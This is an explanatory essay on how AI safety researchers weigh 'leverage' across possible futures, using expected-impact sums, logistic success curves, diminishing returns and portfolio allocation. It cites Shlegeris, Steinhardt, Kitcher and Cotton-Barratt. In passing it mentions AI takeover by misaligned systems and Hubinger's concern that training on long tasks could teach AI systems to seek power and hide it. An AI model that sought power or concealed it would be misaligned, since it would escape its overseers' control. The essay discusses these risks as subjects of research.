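# Neglect of probable low-leverage futures in AI safety prioritization

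## Leverage reasoning and the futures it sets aside

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive, what form it will take, or how dangerous it will be. Many people in the field therefore plan by considering several possible futures, such as ones where AI progress is fast or slow, or where AI is easy or nearly impossible to control, and asking in which of these their own work would do the most good. They use *leverage* to mean how much a given amount of effort would improve the outcome if a particular future came about. Writers on forums, where much of this discussion takes place, often say "world" instead of "future".

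Reasoning about leverage can lead people to work on futures they think are unlikely. In a simplified example, a researcher thinks transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilization on a large scale, has a 20% chance of arriving within three years and an 80% chance of taking more than ten. The researcher can choose between two projects. One builds monitoring tools for the AI systems that companies run today. These tools will be out of date in three years, so they help only if transformative AI comes early. The other trains students, who will be ready to contribute only if it comes late. The researcher picks the monitoring tools for their leverage, even though, by the researcher's own estimate, they will probably achieve nothing.

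### The expected-impact sum

This can be perfectly rational. For each project, the researcher multiplies the probability of each future by the project's leverage in that future, then adds up the products:

expected impact = (probability of future 1 × leverage in future 1) + (probability of future 2 × leverage in future 2) + …

Suppose the monitoring tools would cut the risk of disaster by 10 units if transformative AI comes early, the training project would cut it by 2 units if transformative AI comes late, and each would have no effect in the other case. With a 20% chance of early arrival and an 80% chance of late arrival, the tools score 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and the training scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Because late arrival is four times as likely, the tools score higher only when their leverage is more than four times that of the training. With a leverage of 6 instead of 10, they would score 1.2, which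 is less than the training.

In the newsletter Multiplier, tlevin ran the same calculation with less tidy numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had estimated when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out. Starting from that estimate, tlevin guessed how much more or less a person's work counts in each period.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
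|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

After weighting by leverage, the most likely period drops to last place and the least likely rises to first. tlevin applies this weighting to a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. tlevin assumes that the student has no impact while enrolled, and that the degree makes its holder 40% more effective every year through 2036 and has no effect afterwards. With the unweighted shares, the student gives up 15 points and gains 40% of the 45 points between 2029 and 2036, or 18, so the degree is worthwhile. With the weighted shares, the student gives up 44 points and gains only about 17, so it is not.

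tlevin took the multipliers from a survey on a slightly different question and says they are quite possibly "totally wrong". For the degree this matters less than one might think, because any multiplier above 1.2 for the years before 2029 is enough to tip the choice. For the ranking of the periods it matters a lot. Multipliers of 2 and 1/2 would leave about 32% of the weight before 2029 and 21% after 2036, a much milder reordering.

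The sum also takes the probabilities as given, but some work aims to change them. For example, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a detailed plan in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Someone who campaigns for such a plan is trying to make a slower future more likely. The benefit depends on how much better that future is, and a person who only asks how much they could do in each future will miss it.

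### The terms that go into an estimate

Most of the futures people compare differ in how dangerous AI is and when it arrives. The central idea about danger is *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic explained why this might be hard. A chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves, and developers may one day be unable to spot the bad decisions of an AI system more capable than they are. If alignment fails in systems that are capable enough, the result could be an *AI takeover*, in which misaligned AI systems gain control over humanity's future.

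*P(doom)* is a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but people who quote one often have different catastrophes in mind. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement gives a 0.98 probability of extinction or the loss of any real human control over the future if the research community and the major labs carry on roughly as they have. That figure excludes a dictatorship by a few people with obedient AI systems, which many people would also call doom. Two people can therefore agree on how likely an AI takeover is and still quote very different numbers.

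A person's *timelines* are their probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the threshold roughly where AI could take over if it were misaligned, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Commenters objected that these milestones are vague and could be reached at different times. Ord replied, under the forum copy of *Broad Timelines*, that he wants to forecast the date by which work on AI has to have paid off, and that a more precise milestone would need a second forecast to connect it to that date. Such distributions are wide. Ord told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median is 2038 but that he can't rule out arrival within nine months.

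*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides leverage into two kinds of impact. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the probability of AI takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in a future without takeover, multiplied by the probability that there is no takeover. Someone who puts the probability of takeover at 90% should therefore count only a tenth of any gain from, say, preventing AI-assisted coups.

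The multiplication can also change the answer in less obvious ways. The same note roughly estimates that a future without takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027. So a person who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the later case and 1.2 points in the earlier one has more leverage in the later one. According to the note, a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the earlier date ahead. Its main point is that people who argue about leverage tend to track only the reduction in risk and forget to ask what the reduction is worth.

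Much of this resembles an older test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with its members' time and money. The *importance-tractability-neglectedness* test compares problems by multiplying three quantities. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the present effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few people or dollars the problem already has. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, sets out the arithmetic and calls the first two quantities "scale" and "solvability". If 100 people work on a problem and doubling their number would solve a tenth of it, one more person is a 1% increase and solves roughly 0.1% of the problem. With 1,000 people and the same tractability, one more person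 solves roughly 0.01%.

That last figure, times the importance of the problem, is the *marginal value* of a person's work, the expected benefit of one more unit of effort given the effort already being made. It usually falls as a field grows, because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress. The introductory essay *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* calls the test an equation but acknowledges that hardly anyone tries to solve it.

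Assessing leverage means applying the test to a future instead of a problem, which makes neglectedness harder to judge. One can judge how neglected malaria is by counting today's staff and budgets, but for a future in which transformative AI arrives in 2045, the count also includes everyone who will join the field in the next two decades. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way of accounting for future effort, beyond trying to consider where resources are heading and being wary of extreme scores.

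### Three discounted futures

A *discounted future* is one that people give less effort than its probability alone would justify, because they judge its leverage to be low. Three such futures come up repeatedly.

In one kind of low-leverage future, catastrophe is very likely, and people discount it because they expect one more person's work to leave the outcome unchanged. Holden Karnofsky, in *Success without dignity*, places the most valuable marginal effort where things "could really go lots of different ways". Others draw this idea as an S-shaped success curve, steepest in the middle. The commenter with the 0.98 estimate takes the reasoning to its conclusion and wants most effort to go into preparing for "unlikely timelines in which we get lucky". By that person's own estimate, this sets aside nearly all of the probability.

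In another future, developers solve alignment, and the danger comes from people who misuse AI or use it to concentrate power. People discount this future because it looks likely to go well whatever they do. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the classic version of this argument. If engineers can find and fix alignment problems by trial and error, "we probably survive", so people trying to reduce extinction risk should work on the cases where trial and error fails. The argument is sound for misalignment, but an AI system that does what its user intends will also do so for a user who intends a massacre or a coup. Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, list misalignment as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside misuse, mistakes and structural risks.

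In the remaining future, transformative AI arrives slowly. People discount it because they expect many others, including governments, to be working on the problem too by then, and because a plan made now may not fit a world that has changed so much.

Leverage reasoning can give a future less weight without ignoring it. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic expected safety research to have an "outsized impact" in futures of intermediate difficulty, and less where safety is easy or close to impossible. It still saw a role for itself in sounding the alarm if safety looks unsolvable, and perhaps in helping policymakers with structural risks if it looks easy. It also pointed out that the most pessimistic futures might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, in which case nobody can be sure which future they are discounting.

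### A discount is not the same as neglect

Discounting a future means claiming that one more person working on it would achieve little. A future is neglected if few people work on it, given how likely it is. Discounting and neglect often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

A future that leverage reasoning discounts can still get plenty of work, because most effort in the world comes from people who don't calculate leverage. A company that stops fraudsters from using its chatbot is working on misuse, regardless of how others judge the marginal value. A future can also be neglected without anyone having argued that its leverage is low, because people follow their friends, their funders and popular topics. This is why 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons. If they looked at it carefully and found nothing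 useful to do, their neglect is a reason to stay out.

How effort is spread is less clear than the debate's confident tone suggests. Ord suspects that people who already work on the AI transition have gone beyond hedging against early arrival and are betting on it, but he adds that "it is hard to know the full portfolio of work". tlevin isn't sure that the field's allocation is far from the leverage-weighted one. A commenter under *Broad Timelines* disagrees with Ord, and says that people who research problems other than alignment, such as what to do about power or values after alignment succeeds, almost never ask how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic futures, when much of the risk lies in the desperate ones. These claims partly conflict, and none includes a count of how many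 people work on what. Some of the conflict may be only apparent, since a field can bet on early arrival in its technical work and on late arrival in its thinking about politics.

The discount also depends on how effort is spread, so it can become outdated. For the researcher in the earlier example, building monitoring tools scored 2.0 and training students scored 1.6. Suppose many colleagues make the same calculation and start building monitoring tools. They use the best ideas first, so the leverage of one more tool-builder drops from 10 to 5. The score for building tools falls to 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and the next person to face the choice should train students, even though the probabilities haven't changed and the first researcher made no mistake.

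So someone who thinks a discounted future deserves more work has to show that the next person would do more good there, after multiplying by its probability, than in the futures where people already work. Showing that the future is probable, or even that few people work on it, isn't enough. *Views on when AGI comes*, a forum post expressing doubt that AI will transform the world very soon, more modestly recommends working on what would help if such AI is 20 or 50 years away "in addition to" what would help within ten. It leaves open how many people should do that work.

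## Three reasons a future is discounted

People may discount a future because it would go well by default, because it is hopeless, or because many others are already working on it. One short formula covers all three reasons and gives the size of each discount.

### Deriving the formula

Take a single future. Let P be the chance that it turns out well, given the effort b that people will have put in by the time it matters. The odds of success are P divided by 1 − P, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and an 80% chance means odds of 4. The central assumption is that every doubling of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor. In natural logarithms:

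ln(P / (1 − P)) = c + k × ln(b)

The constant c depends on how hard the problem is in that future, and k depends on how strongly the odds respond to effort. Doubling the effort doubles the odds if k is 1 and quadruples them if k is 2.

To find what a little more effort achieves, differentiate both sides with respect to b. The right side becomes k / b. The left side is ln(P) − ln(1 − P), which changes by 1/P + 1/(1 − P) per unit of change in P, and that sum simplifies to 1 / (P(1 − P)). So:

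(change in P per unit of effort) / (P(1 − P)) = k / b

change in P per unit of effort = P(1 − P) × k / b

This is the future's leverage. Multiplying it by p, the probability that the future comes about, gives the value of one more unit of work:

marginal value = p × P(1 − P) × k / b

The term P(1 − P) discounts both futures where success is likely by default and futures that are nearly hopeless. It is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, 0.09 when the chance of success is 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. A future that is almost certainly safe or almost certainly lost is therefore discounted by a factor of about 25 compared with even odds. Crowding enters through b, so at the same P, twice the effort means half the marginal value. The formula assigns success the same value in every future. If that value differs, it is one more factor to multiply in.

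The 1/b matches the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours finds most likely, but it needs some defense. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a research field should behave roughly this way if its problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and the hard ones aren't, on the whole, more valuable than the easy ones. He tested this on a model field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them in parallel. Between 200 and 1,000 units of effort, the return on an extra unit fell to about a quarter of its initial value, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 2 under the rule. He warns that the rule can break down at the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety may still be near its beginning.

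### An example with equal effort

Suppose three futures differ in how likely they are and how likely they are to go well. The effort b and the responsiveness k are the same in each, so they cancel out.

| Future | Probability (p) | Chance of success (P) | P(1 − P) | p × P(1 − P) | Share of marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 60% | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0285 | 32% |
| Open | 20% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0500 | 57% |
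| Safe | 20% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0095 | 11% |

The open future has the largest share of the value, as leverage reasoning predicts. But the grim future, which many people would dismiss, still has about a third because it is three times as likely. These are shares of the value of the next hour of work, so they don't show how everyone's effort should be divided.

The result depends heavily on the chance of success in the grim future. If that chance is 1% instead of 5%, the grim future's share falls from 32% to 9%, and at 0.1% it falls to 1%. Few people can tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance when they are guessing about events without precedent, yet this guess determines whether the most likely future deserves serious attention or almost none.

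Crowding can also change the order. With the chances of success in the table, the next hour of work does more good in the grim future if people will put more than about 1.75 times as much effort into the open future as into the grim one.

The formula describes small additions of effort, and the results for large ones differ a little. With k = 1, doubling the effort raises the chance of success from 5% to 9.5% in the grim future, from 50% to 67% in the open one and from 95% to 97.4% in the safe one. After weighting by probability, the grim future now accounts for 42% of the gain and the safe one for 7%. So a funder who could double a whole field should discount grim futures somewhat less than one person choosing a job should.

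### From Yudkowsky's dialogue to Shlegeris's advice

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the idea in a 2017 fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a drone company whose boss doesn't take security seriously. She asks Coral, a security expert, to help, saying that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a lot. Coral replies that such a jump is unrealistic. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, some tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%.

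Coral thinks a project with a 15% chance would be different. The same fivefold improvement in its odds would raise that chance to about 47%. People who measure progress in odds rather than probabilities will judge the two improvements equal, but the number of futures that go well depends on the probability.

In the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one reader objected to Coral's million-to-one figure, asking whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. If there is a 1% chance that Coral has misjudged the company and it really has even odds, P(1 − P) averages about 0.0025, some 2,500 times what it would be if she were certainly right. Almost all the value of helping then comes from the possibility that she is wrong, so the help should be chosen to work in that case.

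Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research turned this into general advice in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. He supposes that humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is a logistic function of how much progress people have made on alignment minus how hard the problem is. The curve is steepest where P(doom), here the chance that AI development ends in catastrophe, is 50%, so a project that helps in such futures should usually do more good than one that helps where P(doom) is 1% or 99%. People who put P(doom) below 50% should therefore aim at futures worse than they expect, and people who put it above 50% at futures better than they expect. Shlegeris says many prominent alignment researchers put P(doom) below 50% and often focus on surprisingly bad scenarios for basically this reason.

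*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, shows something similar. He expects developers to succeed if alignment only requires training away bad behavior that they can easily detect. He worries most about training AI systems on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, which could teach them to seek power and hide it. In early 2024 he estimated a 20–25% chance that this would be catastrophic. He wants researchers to study it now, although his estimate implies that it probably won't be catastrophic.

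Shlegeris also separates reasons for believing that things will go badly from reasons for working on the cases where they do. A researcher who studies a far-fetched disaster because of its leverage can agree that it's far-fetched. But if the researcher studies it because an AI system would search for the weak point that allows it, calling it far-fetched doesn't address the argument.

The dialogue had already described a risk that pessimists run if they follow his advice. When Amber hears how bad things are, she suggests assuming that Coral is wrong about everything, since she can only win if that is true. Coral could maybe accept one such assumption in a lifetime, but thinks that making a habit of it is madness, because the unlikely assumptions accumulate. The formula supports her objection. Suppose each convenient assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and that success has a 50% chance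 if all of them hold and a 1% chance otherwise. With one assumption, the convenient future is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the inconvenient one about 0.008. With two, they are worth about the same. With three, the convenient future has a probability of 0.8% and is worth 0.002, a fifth as much as the inconvenient one.

### Steinhardt's replies

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, liked the comparison of 50% with 10% and 90% but replied under the post that it doesn't single out 50%. If everyone else works on futures with a 50% chance of doom and nobody works on those with a 90% chance, the next person should probably work on the 90% ones. If the two futures are equally likely, the formula favors the 90% one once the 50% one has about 2.8 times as much effort.

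He also thinks the problem may well be more tractable, meaning k is larger, in futures with a 10% chance of doom than in those with 50%. It would have to be about 2.8 times larger to cancel the discount for default success. Nobody has measured k in any future, so this is a judgment call. The claim is plausible, though, because ordinary engineering makes steady progress where alignment is easy, while people may not even know what to try where it's hard.

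His last point is that ideas, recruitment, skills and organizations often carry over between futures. Work that helps equally in all three futures in the table scores 0.088, while work specialized for the open future scores 0.05. The general work therefore scores higher as long as it is more than 57% as effective as the specialized work. Steinhardt doesn't think this consideration dominates, but it explains part of his disagreement with Shlegeris about what to work on.

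In a comment collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, Steinhardt put the chance of success at about 85%, mostly because "most things one can think of doing will probably be done." Here default success and crowding have the same cause, because other people's work raises both P and b. To see how much this matters, we can fix the difficulty of the problem so that 1,000 person-years would give even odds, set k = 1, and vary only the effort.

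| Total effort | Chance of success | Gain from one more person-year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 person-years | 9% | 0.083 percentage points |
| 1,000 person-years | 50% | 0.025 percentage points |
| 10,000 person-years | 91% | 0.0008 percentage points |

The future with a 9% chance is now the best place to work, by a factor of more than three, even though P(1 − P) is highest at P = 50%. The logistic curve is steepest at even odds only when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of effort. Measured per person-year, the best point depends on k. At k = 2 it is a 25% chance of success, and it approaches 50% only when the odds respond very steeply to work.

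Whether to discount a future depends on why it looks bad. If the problem is harder than in other futures but will get as much work, discounting that future as hopeless is justified. If the problem is of ordinary difficulty but there will be too little time or too few people to solve it, the low chance of success is a reason to work on that future. A P(doom) estimate alone doesn't distinguish between these cases.

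### What the S-curve takes for granted

Most real problems do not have a smooth curve of their own. Cotton-Barratt models a one-off research problem as a step, unsolved below some amount of effort and solved once effort reaches that amount. The curve is smooth only because nobody knows where the step is. On this view, the S-shape describes a person's uncertainty, and P rises with effort because more effort is more likely to have passed the unknown threshold.

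If someone can't even guess the order of magnitude of the difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to contain the solution. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, a marginal unit of work at effort z has a chance of 1 / (z × ln(y/x)) of solving the problem. This formula still divides by effort but no longer includes P(1 − P). With equally wide ranges and equal effort, the three futures in the earlier table would get 60%, 20% and 20% of the marginal value, matching their probabilities. The penalty for being at 5% instead of 50% comes from assuming that very low and very high difficulties are less likely than middling ones. Cotton-Barratt calls his flat version crude, and a bell-shaped belief is usually more realistic, but the gap between 32% and 60% shows how much the discount depends on this choice.

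*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that people have put between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years into AI safety, compared with 15,000–30,000 for making steam engines safe and about 3.5 million for rocketry up to the end of the Apollo program. Someone who puts the AI safety effort so far at 10,000 person-years, and thinks the problem could require anywhere from that to the rocketry figure, should give the next doubling of effort a 12% chance of solving it. The estimates of past work come largely from AI models and differed several-fold, so the 12% is only an illustration.

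Someone who knows something about where the steps are can no longer rely on the smooth curve. If a problem includes a routine part that takes 1,000 units of effort, the chance of success at 900 units is zero and so is P(1 − P), though the next few hundred units may be the most productive of all. This is one reason to use total eventual effort for b, rather than the effort so far. A large step can also mean that small contributions achieve almost nothing while a big push remains worthwhile. Coral thinks that giving the drone company's boss tips will do nothing, but that a rival project with a real security expert among its founders might work if it had the money to reach the market first.

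The opposite case is a long flat stretch, where more of the usual work hardly changes the odds. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses the example of P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every puzzle with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have spent an estimated 3,000–6,000 person-years on it, far less than Apollo took, but it needs a new idea, which hiring more people may not produce. If alignment is like this, k is close to zero for most current work, and so is the marginal value of that work, however large P is. The essay considers this somewhat implausible, because safety in most fields comes from adding many layers of precautions, but doesn't rule it out.

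When work on a future makes little progress, it is hard to tell why. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality to a problem of unknown difficulty. A failure can then mean that the approach was bad or that the problem is hard. Someone who writes off a future because years of work have changed little there is assuming that the problem is hard. If nearly all that work followed one approach, it is just as possible that the approach was bad.

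## How much effort a discounted future should still get

The shares calculated for the grim, open and safe futures showed where the next hour of work does the most good. Allocating hundreds of people also requires knowing how quickly the value of an hour falls as more people work on the same future. That rate determines whether a low-ranked future should get a smaller share of the people or none.

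### Constant and diminishing returns

A future's *weight* is its probability multiplied by what a fixed amount of effort would achieve there. In the example of the researcher with two projects, early arrival had a weight of 2.0 and late arrival a weight of 1.6.

If returns are constant, the hundredth tool-builder achieves as much as the first. Each person adds 2.0 by building tools and 1.6 by training students, so everyone should build tools. That would still be true if the values were 1.61 and 1.60.

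If returns diminish, the advantage of building tools shrinks as more people do it. The field should add people to work on the higher-weight future until one more person there would achieve no more than one more person working on the other. After that, it should add people to both so that an extra person achieves the same in each, since otherwise the field could achieve more by moving someone between them.

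The lower-weight future's share of effort depends on how quickly returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, effort b in a future of weight w produces w × ln(b), and the next unit adds w / b. The next unit adds the same amount in both futures when effort is proportional to weight, so a field of 100 people would put 56 on tools and 44 on training. If returns instead grow with the square root of effort, they diminish more slowly, and effort should be proportional to the square of the weight, which puts 61 people on tools and 39 on training.

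| Returns | Share for the lower-weight future at 1.25 to 1 | At 3 to 1 | At 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 39% | 10% | 1% |
| Logarithmic | 44% | 25% | 9% |

The logarithmic row has the most evidence. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found support for it in data that included drug approvals and the history of research progress. The economist Robin Hanson's advice also comes close to it. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he wants people who think about the future to study scenarios "roughly proportionally to how likely they are", with something extra for extreme consequences. Hanson worked on whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software), and he defended this by pointing out that perhaps 100 times as many people worked on ordinary AI, which probably wasn't 100 times as likely.

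*How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, a blog post that starts from Hanson's remark, tests the idea with square-root returns. Its first simulation has two scenarios whose probabilities the planner knows exactly. An even split scores about 0.71 on average and the best division about 0.8, so spreading too widely lowers the score only modestly. When the probabilities are only random guesses, the even split does best.

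### When the right amount is zero

Diminishing returns don't guarantee every future a share of effort. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) gives an example from search theory, in which an object lies in one of two places. Suppose the object has an 80% chance of being in the first place, and one unit of effort in the right place finds it 63% of the time.

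The searchers should put about their first 1.4 units of effort into the first place. By then they would have found the object three times out of four if it were there. The chance that it is there and they missed it has dropped to a quarter of 80%, or 20%, the same as the chance that it is in the second place. They should divide any further effort equally between the two. So the second place gets nothing if they have one unit in total, a third of the effort if they have four, and 43% if they have ten.

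A small field can therefore be right to ignore a future that a larger field with the same beliefs should work on. The threshold also rises slowly with the odds. At 10 to 1 the searchers should turn to the second place after 2.3 units, and at 100 to 1 after 4.6. All of this depends on the probabilities being accurate. Hong's main result is that a plan can be best by the searchers' own estimates even though a search based on different estimates would have found the object sooner.

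If returns are logarithmic, the best allocation never gives a discounted future zero effort, because the marginal return, w / b, grows without limit as b approaches zero. This would require a field to staff every conceivable future. But the logarithmic rule is least reliable when work in an area has hardly begun, so it is a poor guide to whether to assign the first few people to a future.

Returns can also rise before they fall. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers scientists choosing between two methods that both make slow progress until enough people join. If a method needs the entire workforce to reach its full promise, everyone should use the more promising one, but if each needs less than half, the workforce can staff both. Likewise, a discounted future that needs a large program before anything works should get either that program or nothing, because a token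 effort would be wasted.

### The three futures with unequal effort

The grim, open and safe futures started with equal effort. Suppose instead that people will put 10 units of effort into the grim future, 60 into the open one and 30 into the safe one. The probabilities (60%, 20% and 20%) and chances of success (5%, 50% and 95%) stay the same. All these numbers are hypothetical.

| Future | p × P(1 − P) | Planned effort | Gain from one more unit | Best division of 100 units |
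|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 0.0285 | 10 | 0.285 percentage points | 65 |
| Open | 0.0500 | 60 | 0.083 percentage points | 23 |
| Safe | 0.0095 | 30 | 0.032 percentage points | 12 |

One more unit of effort is worth about 3.4 times as much in the grim future as in the open one, although the open one scored 1.75 times as high when both received equal effort.

The last column shows the division of effort that gives the highest overall chance of success, taking k as 1 and keeping the difficulty of each future fixed. Under these assumptions, a 50% chance of success would take 190 units of effort in the grim future, 60 in the open one and fewer than 2 in the safe one. Moving to the best division changes the chances of success to 26%, 28% and 88%, and raises the overall chance from 32% to 39%. The grim future gets so much effort because its returns barely diminish at first. While effort is far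 below what a problem needs, doubling it almost doubles the chance of success.

This result depends heavily on the 5% estimate. If 10 units of effort give the grim future only a 1% chance, the next unit there is worth 0.7 times as much as in the open one. The best division then gives the grim future nothing, the open one 79 units and the safe one 21. Someone who thinks 1% and 5% are equally likely should work through both cases, which gives the grim future about 49 units because effort there is worth so much more if the higher figure is right. They shouldn't settle on 3% by instinct or drop the grim future to be safe.

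The size of the field also matters. Even at 1%, a field with 200 units should put about 84 of them into the grim future, because a field that large already supplies the other two futures well.

### Smaller multipliers for early arrival

The same questions apply to the leverage-weighted timeline in Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?* by tlevin, who works on AI policy at the large philanthropic funder. The timeline uses multipliers of 3 before 2029 and 1/3 after 2036, taken from an internal survey in 2024. tlevin doubts these multipliers and thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones.

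The table compares the original multipliers with smaller ones of 1.5 for the years before 2029 and 1/1.5 for the years after 2036.

| Period | Share of important decisions | With 1.5 and 1/1.5 | With 3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 24% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 27% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 28% | 13% |

With the smaller multipliers, the period after 2036 gets the largest share of effort, though the four shares are nearly equal. The years before 2029 get the largest share only if the multiplier is above about 1.67. Larger multipliers shrink the last period's share, but even with multipliers of 6 and 1/6 it still gets about 5%.

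The figure of 3 may be somewhat high for some purposes. If it measures only how much risk a person can remove, the extra 30–50% of value that Forethought sees in later arrival lowers it to between 2 and 2.3. This correction is rough because the dates in the two exercises don't match exactly.

Reading the shares as a plan for dividing the field also requires assuming logarithmic returns. tlevin reads them this way when guessing that the field's actual spread isn't far from them. With square-root returns, the original multipliers would give a much more concentrated plan of 63%, 19%, 12% and 6%.

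Another problem is that the multipliers combine two arguments that tlevin takes from Greenblatt. The first is that early arrival is neglected. The second is that it is tractable, because people already know which companies, techniques and politicians they would be dealing with.

Neglectedness helps the next person decide where to work, but it doesn't determine how much effort each period should get in the end. If it were the only reason the multipliers differ, a multiplier of 3 would mean that the early period is set to get a third as much effort as the middle ones. With logarithmic returns, the best final division of everyone's effort, including that of governments, would then match the importance of the decisions, at 15%, 25%, 20% and 40%. People in AI safety could still be right to concentrate on the early years, provided others do work on the later ones. Only the tractability argument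 is a reason to give the later years a smaller share of the total.

### The field's portfolio and one person's choice

80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends that people who share a goal consider how the whole group would best be divided among areas, then ask which move they could make to bring the group closer to that division. It gives a rough split for a community that agrees on its priorities: 40% of people in the most effective area, 23% in the next one or two, 12% on research into priorities, 15% across neglected areas that might become top priorities, and 10% in areas with a high chance of success. The organization says these figures could easily be off by 10 points or more.

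For someone who only wants to make a catastrophe less likely, the case for spreading effort out is that returns diminish and that people learn from trying different things. People often compare this to an investor's portfolio, but investors diversify because they dislike risk and will accept a lower average return for a steadier one. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) gives a reason specific to AI. Nobody knows how future systems will work, so teams that start from different assumptions make it more likely that some of them will be right.

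A group's best portfolio can include work that every member ranks second. Kitcher imagines chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, either from X-ray images or by building models through guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use X-rays, and they still have not found the structure. Suppose X-rays would succeed 60% of the time with unlimited staff and model-building 20% of the time, and that each extra chemist closes about 5% of the remaining gap to a method's maximum chance of success. With 100 chemists on X-rays, the chance of success is 60%. With 61 on X-rays and 39 on model-building, it is 74%. With fewer than about 22 chemists, all of them should use X-rays.

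Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the two methods can succeed. Only one future will happen, so the assumption is true of futures, and his calculation applies to them directly.

Leverage reasoning requires each person to consider what others are doing, so it prevents the chemists' mistake if people choose one at a time and know the current numbers. If they all choose at once, they can overshoot. In the example with 10, 60 and 30 units, every individual should prefer the grim future, but if everyone moved there, the overall chance of success would fall from 32% to 21%.

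People with the same beliefs can also be right to prioritize different futures, because some have labor to offer and others have money. Forethought thinks that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated soon, and that funders have more if it happens around 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend usefully in a couple of years, before new projects can grow or new researchers can train. If automation comes soon, returns to money therefore diminish faster than returns to experienced people's work, so money and labor should be spread differently across these futures.

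Self-interest can partly produce a good division of effort. Suppose Kitcher's chemists care only about winning a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Some will switch to models because fewer people there would compete for the prize. With the numbers above, they settle at 85 on X-rays and 15 on models, for a 70% chance of success. That is worse than the ideal division but much better than everyone using the same method. Self-interest doesn't produce this split when a method needs a critical mass of people, because someone who switches alone achieves almost nothing and so has no reason to switch. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a funder willing to pay for an entire team could do the same for a future that no researcher would choose to work on alone.

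## Why the highest leverage estimates are usually too high

Every division of effort worked out so far depends on rough estimates of leverage. The errors in these estimates don't cancel out, because people work on the future with the highest estimate, and the highest estimate in a group is more likely than the others to be too high.

### The size of the effect

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and calculated how large it can be. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero. Someone estimates the value of each one without bias but with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates land within 1 of the truth. If the person picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, because it is the largest of three random errors. The average overestimate is 0.56 with two options,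 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten.

The average overestimate is largest when the options have equal value. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the person finds the best option 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first gave 0.22 for this case because of an error in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007. The corrected results show the overestimate shrinking much more slowly as the options move apart.

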